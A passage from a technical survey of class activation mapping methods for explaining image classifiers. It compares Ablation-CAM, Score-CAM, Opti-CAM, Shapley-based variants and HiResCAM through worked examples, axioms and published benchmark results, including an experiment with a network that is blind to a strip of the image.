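Normalising by the class score breaks the criterion because a map's size then counts twice, once in the drop and again when the weight multiplies the map. Suppose a network ends in global average pooling and a linear layer that gives each of two 2×2 maps a weight of 1. The first map has an 8 in the top left cell, the second has a 4 in the bottom right, and all other cells are zero. Their means are 2 and 1, so the score is 3. Removing only the first map lowers the score by 2, and removing only the second lowers it by 1.

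| Normaliser | Map weights | Top left cell | Bottom right cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class score | 2/3 and 1/3 | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| Sum of activations | 1/4 and 1/4 | 2 | 1 |

The top left cell contributed twice as much as the bottom right, but normalising by the class score makes it appear four times as bright. The proof that Ablation-CAM matches CAM on a ResNet therefore holds only for Fu and colleagues' version.

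Ablation-CAM satisfies sensitivity exactly, but not completeness. On VGG-16, the total of its heatmap differed from the class score by 14.5% on average, compared with 5% for XGrad-CAM, because drops measured one map at a time don't necessarily add up to the score. Ablation-CAM also did no better in Fu and colleagues' masking test, where confidence fell by 48.4% with Ablation-CAM and 49.1% with XGrad-CAM. XGrad-CAM's approximation seems to lose little, and it took 0.021 seconds per image, compared with 0.735 for Ablation-CAM.

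### Using each map as a mask

*Score-CAM* finds a map's weight by changing the image:

1. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the image by the result, which darkens the places where the filter responded weakly.
3. Run the whole network on the masked image.
4. Take as the weight the amount by which the output for the class exceeds its value for a baseline image, such as a black one.

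The weighted sum and final ReLU are the same as in Grad-CAM. Cai describes a further step that applies a softmax across the maps to the masked images' class scores. This makes every weight positive, so even a map that counted against the class adds to the heatmap.

Score-CAM's weight for a feature map measures how the image region highlighted by the map affects the score, not how the map itself does. Suppose two filters both respond to a dog's head, but the network's final layer uses only one of them to compute the "boxer" score. Their masks are nearly identical, so they get nearly the same weight, although removing the unused map would leave the score unchanged. As attributions to feature maps, these weights violate the null-feature property. The heatmap may still be reasonable, since both maps highlight pixels that do raise the score. Score-CAM is closer to the older technique of covering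 patches of the image, with the feature maps determining the shapes of the patches.

*Poly-CAM* (2022) also measures how much the output falls when the region is hidden, on the reasoning that an important region should raise the output when shown and lower it when hidden. The two measurements can differ widely. In a photograph of two hens, for example, either hen may be enough for the network to recognise the class, so showing one raises the output a lot but hiding one barely lowers it.

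For FD-CAM, Li and colleagues take a similar pair of measurements, the changes in score from switching groups of similar feature maps on and from switching them off. They combine these changes with gradient-based weights to separate the classes better.

### Searching for the best mask

Opti-CAM searches for a whole set of map weights at once. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) describes it as optimising the heatmap separately for each image with a standard numerical procedure. The aim is to make the masked image score as highly as possible:

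$$\max_{\alpha}\; S_c(I \odot M_\alpha)$$

Here $M_\alpha$ is the heatmap $\sum_k\alpha_k A^k$, enlarged and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies it by the image $I$ pixel by pixel.

Opti-CAM's search optimizes almost the same quantity that removal tests measure when they multiply the image by its heatmap. A good result for Opti-CAM on such a test therefore shows mainly that the search worked. Only a different kind of test, such as deleting the highlighted pixels, could give independent evidence of faithfulness.

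An attribution is meant to show which parts of the photograph the network used, but the search looks for a part that is enough for the network to recognise the class. If a network recognised a dogsled partly by the snow, a mask showing only the dogs might still score highly, and the heatmap would leave out the snow. The search also adjusts 512 map weights in VGG-16 to maximise a single number, so quite different heatmaps could reach nearly the same score.

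Knowing which parts of an image are enough for recognition can be useful, for example to check whether a classifier would still recognise a horse without the watermark. But a high score for the masked image isn't evidence that the original score depended on the same parts of the image.

### The Shapley value

Ablation tests each map with all the others present, so it can miss maps that duplicate each other. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation, also considers cases where some of the others are absent. It requires a set $D$ of $n$ players and a function $U$ that gives the worth of every subset of them. Let the players join one at a time in some order, and record how much the worth rises when player $i$ joins. The Shapley value is the average of this rise over all $n!$ orders:

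$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[U(P^i_\pi \cup \{i\}) - U(P^i_\pi)\big]$$

where $P^i_\pi$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$.

Suppose the players are two feature maps and the worth is the class score. In one network the maps are redundant, so either alone gives the full score of 10. Another network needs both maps to reach that score.

| | Redundant maps | Both maps needed |
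|---|---|---|
| Score with neither map | 0 | 0 |
| Score with one map | 10 | 0 |
| Score with both maps | 10 | 10 |
| Credits from ablation | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 |
| Shapley values | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

As with the earlier two-feature scores, ablation gives each map too little credit when the maps are redundant and too much when the network needs both. The Shapley value averages the credit each map gets over both orders of adding them. The first map added gets 10 and the second gets 0 if they are redundant, and the reverse if the network needs both, so each map averages 5 in both cases.

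Shapley values give the correct total in both cases, but they assign the same credits to two networks that would respond very differently to losing a map. This is another example of Ancona and colleagues' point that one number per feature can't describe how features act together.

Cai lists four axioms that together single out the Shapley value:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Dummy player | If adding $i$ never changes the worth of any subset, $\phi_i = 0$ |
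| Symmetry | If adding $i$ or $j$ to any subset without them gives the same worth, $\phi_i = \phi_j$ |
| Efficiency | $\sum_i\phi_i = U(D) - U(\emptyset)$ |
| Linearity | The credits for $aU_1 + bU_2$ are $a$ times those for $U_1$ plus $b$ times those for $U_2$ |

The dummy player axiom is the null-feature property, and efficiency is completeness. Symmetry is what forces the even split between the redundant maps.

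Uniqueness is a strong argument for the Shapley value, but it applies only after someone has chosen the players, the output to explain, and what it means for a player to be absent. Different choices give different heatmaps that all satisfy the axioms. The Shapley value is also complete and linear, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to it, and its credits don't necessarily show how the score would respond to a small change.

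Calculating exact Shapley values is infeasible for VGG-16's last convolutional layer, whose 512 maps have about $10^{154}$ subsets. Researchers either sample random orders of the maps or approximate the head with a simpler function.

### Feature maps as players

*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, which introduced LIFT-CAM, treats the feature maps as the players. It sets absent maps to zero and uses the raw class score as the worth of a set of maps. It first tests whether Shapley values make good map weights by estimating them from sampled orderings of the maps in VGG-16, then measuring how far confidence falls when only the highlighted parts of the image remain.

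| Orders sampled | ImageNet | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.16% | 22.93% |
| 10 | 27.54% | 17.53% |
| 100 | 27.48% | 16.71% |

More accurate Shapley values gave better results on this test, though most of the gain came from the first ten orders. Even 100 orders take about 51,000 runs of the head per image.

LIFT-CAM replaces the sampling with one backward pass. It applies DeepLIFT's rule through the head, with zero as the reference for every cell, and adds up the credits within each map. The map weights then sum to $S_c(A) - S_c(0)$, as efficiency requires. In the supplementary material to their paper, Jung and Oh prove that these weights are the exact Shapley values, up to a constant factor, when the head is linear. Each map adds the same amount to a linear head's score whichever other maps are present, so the order in which maps are added doesn't matter and ablation gives the same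 result.

The table compares six methods on VGG-16. Similarity is the cosine similarity between a method's map weights and Shapley values estimated from 10,000 orders. A similarity of 1 means the weights are proportional to the Shapley values. The other columns give Jung and Oh's averages over ten samples of 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Similarity to Shapley values | Fall in confidence, highlighted parts kept (lower is better) | Fall in confidence, highlighted parts removed (higher is better) |
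|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.489 | 32.07% | 30.77% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.385 | 28.99% | 27.21% |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.406 | 30.52% | 30.46% |
| Score-CAM | 0.195 | 28.33% | 24.81% |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.972 | 28.17% | 32.00% |
| LIFT-CAM | 0.980 | 27.94% | 32.40% |

LIFT-CAM did better than Ablation-CAM in all ten samples on both tests, but by less than half a point on average. Its main advantage is speed. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression, reached a similarity of only 0.708 with 512 runs of the head. It overtook LIFT-CAM only with 5,120 runs, when it reached 0.994.

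Score-CAM came close to the best methods when the highlighted parts were kept, and did worst when they were removed. We would expect this from a method that chooses its weights by keeping parts of the image. The brightness of its heatmaps may also have helped, because in tests that used only the ranking of the pixels, Score-CAM came last of the six methods for both adding and deleting pixels.

The similarity of 0.972 for Ablation-CAM suggests that redundancy is a smaller problem in VGG-16 than the two-map example implies. Similar maps alone don't cause this problem. If the head adds up ten similar maps, removing one lowers the score by that map's share, so ablation weights it correctly. Ablation fails only where the head saturates, because the remaining maps can then make up the loss. However, cosine similarity doesn't change when every weight is underestimated by the same factor, and it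 depends mostly on the largest weights. The similarity was also lower on other datasets, at 0.888 for PASCAL VOC and 0.908 for COCO, another collection of everyday photographs.

The low similarities for Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM are partly an artefact of units. Their weights give the change in score per unit of activation, whereas a Shapley value gives a whole map's contribution to the score. In the earlier two-map example, Grad-CAM's weights are both 1/4 and the Shapley values are 2 and 1. The cosine similarity is only 0.95, although Grad-CAM's heatmap accounts for the score exactly. A fairer comparison would first multiply each Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM weight by the sum of its map's activations. XGrad-CAM would then probably come close to Ablation-CAM, since Fu and colleagues found that XGrad-CAM's map totals were fairly close to the true drops in score from switching maps off.

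LIFT-CAM's heatmaps have the same mismatch. LIFT-CAM multiplies each map by the map's total contribution, which already reflects the size of its activations, so size counts twice, as in the original Ablation-CAM. In the two-map example, the heatmap's cells are 16 and 4 when the real contributions are 2 and 1. The heatmap isn't complete even though the map weights are. Dividing each Shapley value by the sum of the map's activations would fix this.

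Counting size twice may improve the test results. On ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM should reproduce CAM's exact attribution, confidence fell by 15.80% with Grad-CAM and 13.21% with LIFT-CAM when the highlighted parts were kept. When they were removed, it fell by 41.79% with Grad-CAM and 45.02% with LIFT-CAM. If this result is sound, good test results depend on something other than an exact division of the score among cells, perhaps stronger contrast in the heatmap. But Jung and Oh also report 13.36% for XGrad-CAM, which should match Grad-CAM exactly at the layer that feeds the pooling. The set-up probably differed in some detail, such as the target layer, so the comparison with CAM is uncertain.

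LIFT-CAM's approximation also gets worse at layers further from the output, because the rule passes through more nonlinear steps. Its similarity to the Shapley values was 0.980 at VGG-16's last convolutional layer, 0.924 one layer earlier and 0.879 two layers earlier.

### Positions as players

A map's Shapley value measures how much one filter's responses mattered in total but not where they mattered, so LIFT-CAM distributes that value across positions in proportion to the map's values. The alternative is to treat each position on the grid as a player that holds the values of all the maps at that position. Each position's Shapley value is then the value of one heatmap cell.

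Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Shap-CAM*, took this approach, with the class probability as the worth. Their heatmap has no map weights. They estimated it by sampling 10,000 orders, which requires nearly two million runs of the head per image on VGG-16's 14×14 grid. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, confidence fell by 28.0% when only the highlighted parts remained, compared with 31.5% for Score-CAM and 47.8% for Grad-CAM. These figures aren't comparable with those in the previous table, because Zheng and colleagues limited how many pixels each heatmap could highlight.

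Zheng and colleagues replace absent cells with an average activation, whereas LIFT-CAM uses zero, and this choice can change what the credits mean. Suppose a network ends in global average pooling and each map's absent cells take that map's own average. Removing every position then leaves all the averages, and so the score, unchanged. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the difference between the scores before and after removal, so their total is zero however large the score is. The heatmap would therefore show which places provided more or less evidence than average. If absent cells are set to zero instead, the credits add up to everything the maps contributed to the score.

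Cai also treats positions as players, sets absent ones to zero, and avoids sampling by approximating the head. Let $X$ be the vector of all the activations in the target layer, $X_j$ the same vector with everything except position $j$ set to zero, and $X_P$ the vector that keeps only the positions in a set $P$. If $g$ is the gradient of $U$ at $X$, the first-order approximation is

$$U(X_P) \approx U(X) + g^\top(X_P - X)$$

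Adding position $j$ to $P$ raises this by $g^\top X_j$, whichever positions are already there. The average over all orders is therefore the same amount:

$$\phi_j \approx g^\top X_j = \sum_k G^k_jA^k_j$$

This is the formula for HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient. If we replace each gradient with its mean over the map, we get Grad-CAM's formula, $\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k_j$.

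Cai presents this as a theoretical foundation for both methods, but it supports HiResCAM much better than Grad-CAM, because the Shapley value doesn't justify averaging the gradients. Cai's reason for averaging is that gradients can be noisy, while the maps reliably preserve the layout of the image, and Cai acknowledges that averaging may lose the link to the Shapley value. At the last layer of a ResNet, however, averaging doesn't change the gradients and the first-order approximation of the raw score is exact, so CAM's map gives the exact Shapley value of every position.

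### ShapleyCAM

The first-order approximation ignores interactions between positions. To include some of them, Cai adds the second-order term $\tfrac12(X_P - X)^\top H(X_P - X)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at $X$. When position $j$ joins $P$, this term changes by

$$\tfrac12X_j^\top HX_j - X^\top HX_j + X_P^\top HX_j$$

In a random order, every other position is equally likely to come before or after $j$. On average, then, $X_P$ is half of everything except position $j$, or $\tfrac12(X - X_j)$. Substituting this cancels the terms with $X_j$ on both sides and leaves $-\tfrac12X^\top HX_j$. The approximate Shapley value and ShapleyCAM's map weight are therefore

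$$\phi_j \approx \big(g - \tfrac12HX\big)^\top X_j, \qquad \alpha_k^c = \frac1Z\sum_j\big[g - \tfrac12HX\big]^k_j$$

Suppose a single map has two cells with values 2 and 3, and the score is their product, 6. The gradients are 3 and 2, so the first-order credits are 6 and 6, twice the score in total. The second-order correction halves the gradients to 1.5 and 1, which gives credits of 3 and 3, the exact Shapley values. But ShapleyCAM averages the corrected gradients to 1.25, so the credits become 2.5 and 3.75. Their total, 6.25, is much closer to the score than the first-order total of 12, but the credits are no longer equal.

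To second order, $g - \tfrac12HX$ is the gradient the network would have if every activation were half as strong. ShapleyCAM is therefore closely related to integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the whole path from zero. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) combines Shapley weights and integrated gradients more explicitly, but for input features rather than feature maps. In its own example, the credits add up to 8.5, but completeness requires 11.

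The correction depends on curvature, and most image classifiers have little of it. For the raw score of a ReLU network, $H$ is zero almost everywhere, so ShapleyCAM would be identical to Grad-CAM. Cai uses the ReST score, $S_c + \ln P_c$, and in such networks all the curvature comes from $\ln P_c$. When the network is very confident, even that curvature is close to zero. Second derivatives at $X$ also cannot detect ReLUs that would switch on or off if positions were removed, and this switching is the main source of interactions in VGG-16's head.

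So the tiny gains are unsurprising. Cai tested 12 networks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using ReST for every method. The main measure was ADCC, which combines how well the heatmap preserves the network's confidence, how small it is and how consistent it is into one score out of 100.

| Map weights | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.77 | 46.40 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 77.20 | 79.01 |
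| Grad-CAM | 78.64 | 78.14 |
| ShapleyCAM | 78.77 | 78.25 |

On ResNet-50, ShapleyCAM's ADCC was 0.13 points higher than Grad-CAM's, less than half a percent of the gap between Grad-CAM and random weights. With the layer before the pooling as target, the gain ranged from 0.05 to 0.15 points across all 12 networks. It came from heatmaps that were very slightly smaller and more consistent, not from finding regions that mattered more to the network. On ResNet-50, confidence fell by 13.85% with ShapleyCAM and 13.84% with Grad-CAM when the highlighted parts were kept, and by 43.84% and 43.82% when they were removed.

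On VGG-16, where the choice of method should matter more, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM (78.81) both scored higher than ShapleyCAM, even though Grad-CAM++'s derivation is flawed. Cai doubts that a high score means a method like Grad-CAM++ explains reliably, because such methods tend to highlight the foreground whatever the target class. That seems right, but the same doubt must then apply to ShapleyCAM's much smaller lead over Grad-CAM.

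### Computing cost

The amount of compute a method needs depends on how many times it runs the network and whether it runs the whole network or only the head.

| Method | Work for each image |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | One forward pass and one partial backward pass |
| ShapleyCAM | The same, plus one more backward pass |
| LIFT-CAM | One forward pass and one modified backward pass |
| Ablation-CAM | One run of the head for every map |
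| Score-CAM | One run of the whole network for every map |
| Shap-CAM | One run of the head for every position in each of 10,000 orders |

ShapleyCAM is fast because it computes only the product $HX$, not the full matrix $H$. Standard software can compute this product in one extra backward pass. For all 50,000 images on ResNet-50, Cai reports about 30 minutes for Grad-CAM, 40 minutes for ShapleyCAM and more than 32 hours for Score-CAM. Cai left gradient-free methods out of the experiments because they are so slow, so the results don't show whether ShapleyCAM does better or worse than Score-CAM or Ablation-CAM.

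Score-CAM therefore took at least 64 times as long as Grad-CAM in Cai's measurements, whereas Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured a ratio of about eight. The ratio depends on the network, the hardware and how many masked images the software processes at once. Two seconds per image hardly matters to a doctor checking one scan, but it does to someone searching a large dataset for signs that a classifier relies on a watermark.

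In a network like ResNet-50, removing a map lowers the raw score by exactly $w_k^c$ times the map's mean, so Ablation-CAM can replace 2,048 runs of the head with one multiplication per map. The extra runs are worth considering only when the head is nonlinear, as in VGG-16, or when the target layer lies earlier in the network.

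## When one weight covers the whole map: credit for places the network does not use

The methods described so far assign different weights to feature maps, but nearly all of them multiply each whole map by a single number. This assumes that a filter's response affects the head's output in the same way wherever it occurs. A head with a separate weight for each position can use a filter's response in one place and not in another, which a single map weight can't represent.

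### A response that the head ignores

Suppose the target layer has one 2×2 feature map $A$, and the head is a single linear layer with one weight in $w$ for each cell:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = 4$$

The filter responded equally strongly in the top left and the bottom right, but the whole score comes from the top left. The bottom right cell has a weight of zero, so no response there could change the score.

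The gradient of a linear function is its weights, so here it is 1 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the cells, which gives the map a weight of 1/4. XGrad-CAM weights the average by the activations and gets 4/8. Fu and colleagues' version of Ablation-CAM also gets 4/8, by dividing the drop in score when the map is removed (4) by the sum of the map's activations (8). Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, so it has no single weight for the map.

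| Method | Map weight | Top left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HiResCAM | – | 4 | 0 | 4 |

XGrad-CAM and Ablation-CAM exactly satisfy both of Fu and colleagues' requirements, completeness and sensitivity, but they still give half the credit to a cell that can't affect the score. This violates the null-feature property at the level of cells.

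A better map weight would not help. With only one map, any positive weight makes the two cells equally bright, and after rescaling the first three heatmaps in the table are identical. The map's Shapley value of 4 is correct for the map as a whole but does not show where in the map the score came from. With several maps, the credit for an unused cell is a weighted sum of all the responses there, so it is zero only if all the responses are zero or the positive and negative terms happen to cancel.

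A single weight can also make evidence against a class look like evidence for it. If the bottom right cell had a weight of −0.5, it would lower the score from 4 to 2, but the mean gradient would be 1/8 and Grad-CAM would give both cells a credit of 0.5. As Draelos and Carin explain, multiplying any feature map by a single weight preserves the relative sizes of the original responses and either keeps all their signs or reverses them all.

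### HiResCAM

HiResCAM leaves out Grad-CAM's averaging step. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same cell, then adds up the products over the maps:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k G^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

The usual ReLU, rescaling and enlargement follow. HiResCAM (High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping) preserves the variation in the gradient from cell to cell. Despite the name, its grid is no finer than Grad-CAM's.

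The proof of its faithfulness covers networks whose head is one linear layer. If $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ is the weight from cell $(i,j)$ of map $k$ to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant, the score is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij}$$

Differentiating with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ gives $G^k_{ij} = w^{c,k}_{ij}$. The inner sum is therefore both the HiResCAM value for cell $(i,j)$ and the amount the head added to the score for that cell. These values sum to $S_c - b_c$ over all cells. Setting one cell to zero in every map lowers the score by exactly that cell's credit, so sensitivity and the null-feature property also hold for cells.

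Draelos and Carin compare such a network to a regression on features that the convolutional layers extract. In a regression $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ explain one prediction, and HiResCAM computes the same products for an image. The gradients here are the head's weights, so HiResCAM does not need a backward pass.

The proof establishes slightly less than the paper's claim that HiResCAM shows the locations the model used, because each cell's value is a net contribution. If one filter's response in a cell adds 4 to the score and another's subtracts 4, HiResCAM gives the cell zero, although the network used both responses. As with CAM, the guarantee also covers only cells, not the pixels beneath them.

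### How much the averaging changes

To compare the two methods, Draelos and Carin needed networks for which the methods produce different heatmaps. They modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, another common image classifier, so that each ended in one linear layer without global average pooling. They trained both networks on 7,087 photographs of 20 kinds of object and compared the heatmaps on 1,449 other photographs.

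They measured the distance between each heatmap and the "locations the model used" as the square root of the summed squared differences. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily zero for every class, because the proof defines the locations used as the HiResCAM map itself. Grad-CAM's distances ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes on the ResNet variant, and from 0.70 for potted plants to 2.80 for aeroplanes on the DenseNet variant. Aeroplanes, birds, cats and dogs had the four largest distances on both networks. Grad-CAM's averaging therefore affected its heatmaps even in networks that nobody had designed to ignore part of the image, though it is hard to judge from these distances how badly a heatmap would mislead someone.

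In a crowd study, 42 paid workers compared the two heatmaps from the ResNet variant side by side for 250 image-class pairs, without knowing which was which. Five workers answered each of three questions about every pair, giving 3,750 judgements. They more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be bigger in 16 of the 20 classes, and smoother or rounder in all 20. They also more often judged it to be better focused on the object.

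Grad-CAM's larger highlighted areas probably explain why it was better at segmentation, the task of marking all of an object's pixels. Suppose the two active cells in the 2×2 example lie on a hen's head and tail, and the network uses only the head. Grad-CAM highlights both, which covers more of the hen but wrongly credits the tail. Draelos and Carin traced one real example through all 512 maps and found that Grad-CAM gave more emphasis to maps that happened to cover more of the object. The two methods shared ten of their 12 most important maps, so much of the difference in that image came from where they placed credit within the maps.

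Grad-CAM's advantage in segmentation wasn't uniform across classes. On the DenseNet variant, HiResCAM had higher overlap in nine of the 20 classes, including aeroplanes (35.5% against 30.6%). Grad-CAM's largest leads were on sofas, potted plants and TV monitors. Draelos and Carin gave each method its best cut-off for each class and network, so a poor choice of cut-off doesn't explain these differences.

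In a medical setting, the extra area can give a false impression of what a classifier uses. Draelos and Carin also show heatmaps for a network trained on chest CT scans. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM made it look as if the network had used the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM heatmaps might reject a classifier that was using a sensible part of the scan. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

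### Networks that are blind to part of the image

If someone builds a network that cannot use part of an image, any credit given to that part is certainly wrong, and no one has to decide which locations an ordinary network used. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) gave an early example for networks that measure how similar two images are, as in reverse image search. Its similarity function sets the left half of the second image's feature maps to zero, then averages each feature map of both images and compares the two lists of averages.

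Nothing on the left of the second image can then affect the similarity, so the gradient there is zero. Grad-CAM averages it with the gradient on the right, which spreads the positive credit from the right half to the left. This happens even though the function contains global average pooling, because the mask comes between the feature maps and the pooling, so the gradient still varies across each map.

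Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, asked whether the same thing happens in image classifiers, first with a theorem and then with a trained network. The theorem concerns an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. They set all the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid to zero, so the network does not use that half, apart from some effects at the boundary. They draw the filters and the remaining weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$.

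Suppose there are $K > 20$ filters, each map has $Z$ cells before pooling and $Z'$ after it, and $m$ is the patch of the image that a filter covers at cell $(i,j)$. The average Grad-CAM value for that cell over all the random draws satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big] \;\ge\; \frac{K-20}{\sqrt{K}}\,\sqrt{\frac{Z'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{Z}\,\lVert m\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert m\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black. It doesn't depend on whether the cell lies in the half that the network uses or the half it ignores, only on how bright the image is there.

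Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM highlights every part of the image where there is some activity. The theorem is weaker, because it concerns an average over random networks. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so an active cell's value before the final ReLU is positive in about half of these networks and negative in the rest. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the average is positive. In any one random network, an active cell that the network doesn't use has only about an even chance of being highlighted. A used cell has the same chance, so the heatmap doesn't show which cells the network uses.

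The theorem also provides little information about training. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that a network's weights stay close to their starting values in certain regimes, but they treat the trained case as an open question and test it directly.

### The blind strip

They removed the final pooling from VGG-16, so that the first fully connected layer takes a 14×14 grid as input, and held that layer's weights for the bottom nine rows of the grid at zero throughout training. The cells in the top five rows still depend on wide patches of the image, so pixels some way below those rows can also affect the scores. Only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, cannot affect any score.

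After training on ImageNet, the masked network's top prediction was correct for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The drop in accuracy was probably small because ImageNet photographs tend to have their subject in the centre.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 test images, with one animal inside the strip and another of the same kind above it. For the first set, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. The joins are obvious, so for the second set they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another, and cropped the pictures so that the lower animal lay mostly in the strip.

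They then computed heatmaps for the class the network predicted and measured

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert L_{\text{strip}}\rVert_2}{\lVert L\rVert_2}$$

where $L$ is the heatmap after enlargement. The table gives the average as a percentage. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, later added Opti-CAM to the comparison. Eigen-CAM, which is also new here, takes the main pattern of variation in the feature maps as its heatmap and uses no information about the class.

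| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

The measure takes a square root, so these figures are larger than the strip's share of the heatmap's total squared brightness. A completely uniform heatmap would score 49%, although the strip covers only 24% of the image. A score of 22.7% means that the strip holds about 5% of the squared brightness. Grad-CAM therefore put much less credit there than an even spread would, but still enough to highlight an animal that the network couldn't see. Eigen-CAM did no better than a uniform heatmap, which makes sense for a method that ignores the network's head.

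Every method that assigns one weight to a whole map failed to some degree, including the two that get their weights by running the network on altered inputs. Score-CAM correctly measures that a filter's mask raises the score. But if the filter responded to both animals, the whole increase comes from the upper animal, and the resulting weight still applies to both.

The differences among the other methods fit this account. Grad-CAM++ discards negative gradients, so it has no negative map weights to cancel false credit in the strip. Opti-CAM searches for the mask that gives the highest score, and darkening a strip the network doesn't use doesn't raise the score. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

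$\mu$ probably understates how much of the credit is misplaced. The head does not use nine rows of cells, which lie over the bottom 144 rows of pixels, but $\mu$ counts only credit in the bottom 54. Grad-CAM can also highlight unused cells above those 54 rows. $\mu$ has to exclude these cells because the pixels there can still affect the score through other cells.

The same gap shows a limit of HiResCAM. Its heatmap is zero across all nine rows of ignored cells, which leaves about 61% of the image blank after smooth enlargement, even though only 24% of the image has no effect on the score. HiResCAM's zero in the table means that it never credits the strip, but it can leave out pixels above the strip that did affect the score.

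The experiment shows that these methods can highlight parts of an image that can't affect the network's output, and that a user couldn't tell this from the heatmap. It doesn't measure how wrong Grad-CAM is on an ordinary VGG-16, where no large region is cut off from the output. DiFull, an earlier benchmark, applies the same idea to grids of several images.

### Heads with more than one layer

VGG-16's head has three fully connected layers, so the proof for HiResCAM doesn't cover the masked network. HiResCAM still gave the strip no credit, because a cell that can never change the score has a gradient of zero for every image, and so the product of its gradient and activation is also zero. For any head that has a gradient, HiResCAM therefore has the null-feature property for cells.

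It no longer gives the correct amount of credit to cells that can matter. Draelos and Carin say that for heads with several layers, neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM is guaranteed to highlight only relevant locations. The following examples use a single cell with the value $a = 4$ and heads built from ReLUs. The last column shows the average gradient as the cell rises from 0 to 4, multiplied by 4.

| Score as a function of $a$ | Score at 4 | Score at 0 | HiResCAM | Averaged gradient |
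|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-3)$ | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2-a)$ | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

In the first case, HiResCAM credits the cell with four times its actual contribution. In the second, the gradient saturates, so HiResCAM gives no credit to a cell that accounts for the whole score. In the third, it highlights a cell whose removal would leave the score unchanged.

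Hamilton and colleagues propose a remedy that amounts to integrated gradients on the feature maps. If $B^k$ is map $k$ at the reference and $G^k_{ij}(t)$ is the gradient at a fraction $t$ of the way from the reference maps to the image's maps, the credit for a cell is

$$L_{ij} = \sum_k \big(A^k_{ij} - B^k_{ij}\big)\int_0^1 G^k_{ij}(t)\,dt$$

This satisfies completeness and the null-feature property for cells, and it gives the last column of the table. HiResCAM is the special case with a zero reference and a single gradient, taken at the image. Hamilton and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM matches this special case only if the gradient is constant across each map.

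Their test on product photographs suggests that the change helps in practice. They blurred the 30% of pixels that each method ranked highest and measured how far the similarity between two images fell. With DenseNet-121, the similarity fell by 0.18 for the integrated version and 0.13 for Grad-CAM. The drawback is that the integrated version requires the head's gradient at many points, while HiResCAM requires it at only one.

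### Zero as the reference

Even with a linear head, HiResCAM's credits are exact only relative to an activation of zero. In the 2×2 example, the top left cell gets a credit of 4 because its response was 4 above zero. If a blank image already produced a response of 3 there, the photograph raised the score by only 1. Using the blank image's maps as the reference would reduce the credit to 1.

A zero reference also hides the effect of missing features. Suppose a filter for whiskers usually has a response of 2 around an animal's mouth, and the classification head gives it a weight of 1 for "tiger cat". If the whiskers are missing, the response is 0 and HiResCAM gives the filter no credit or blame, even though the score is 2 lower than it would be with the usual response.

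Hamilton and colleagues make use of the choice of reference. When they asked why two photographs of guitar players were similar, the explanation focused on the guitar. When they used a photograph of a guitar alone as the reference, the explanation focused on the player, since the guitar no longer distinguished the better match. Both explanations can be correct because the two questions are different. But a cell that the head ignores gets no credit under any reference, because its gradient is zero all along the path.

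### Is there a case for averaging?

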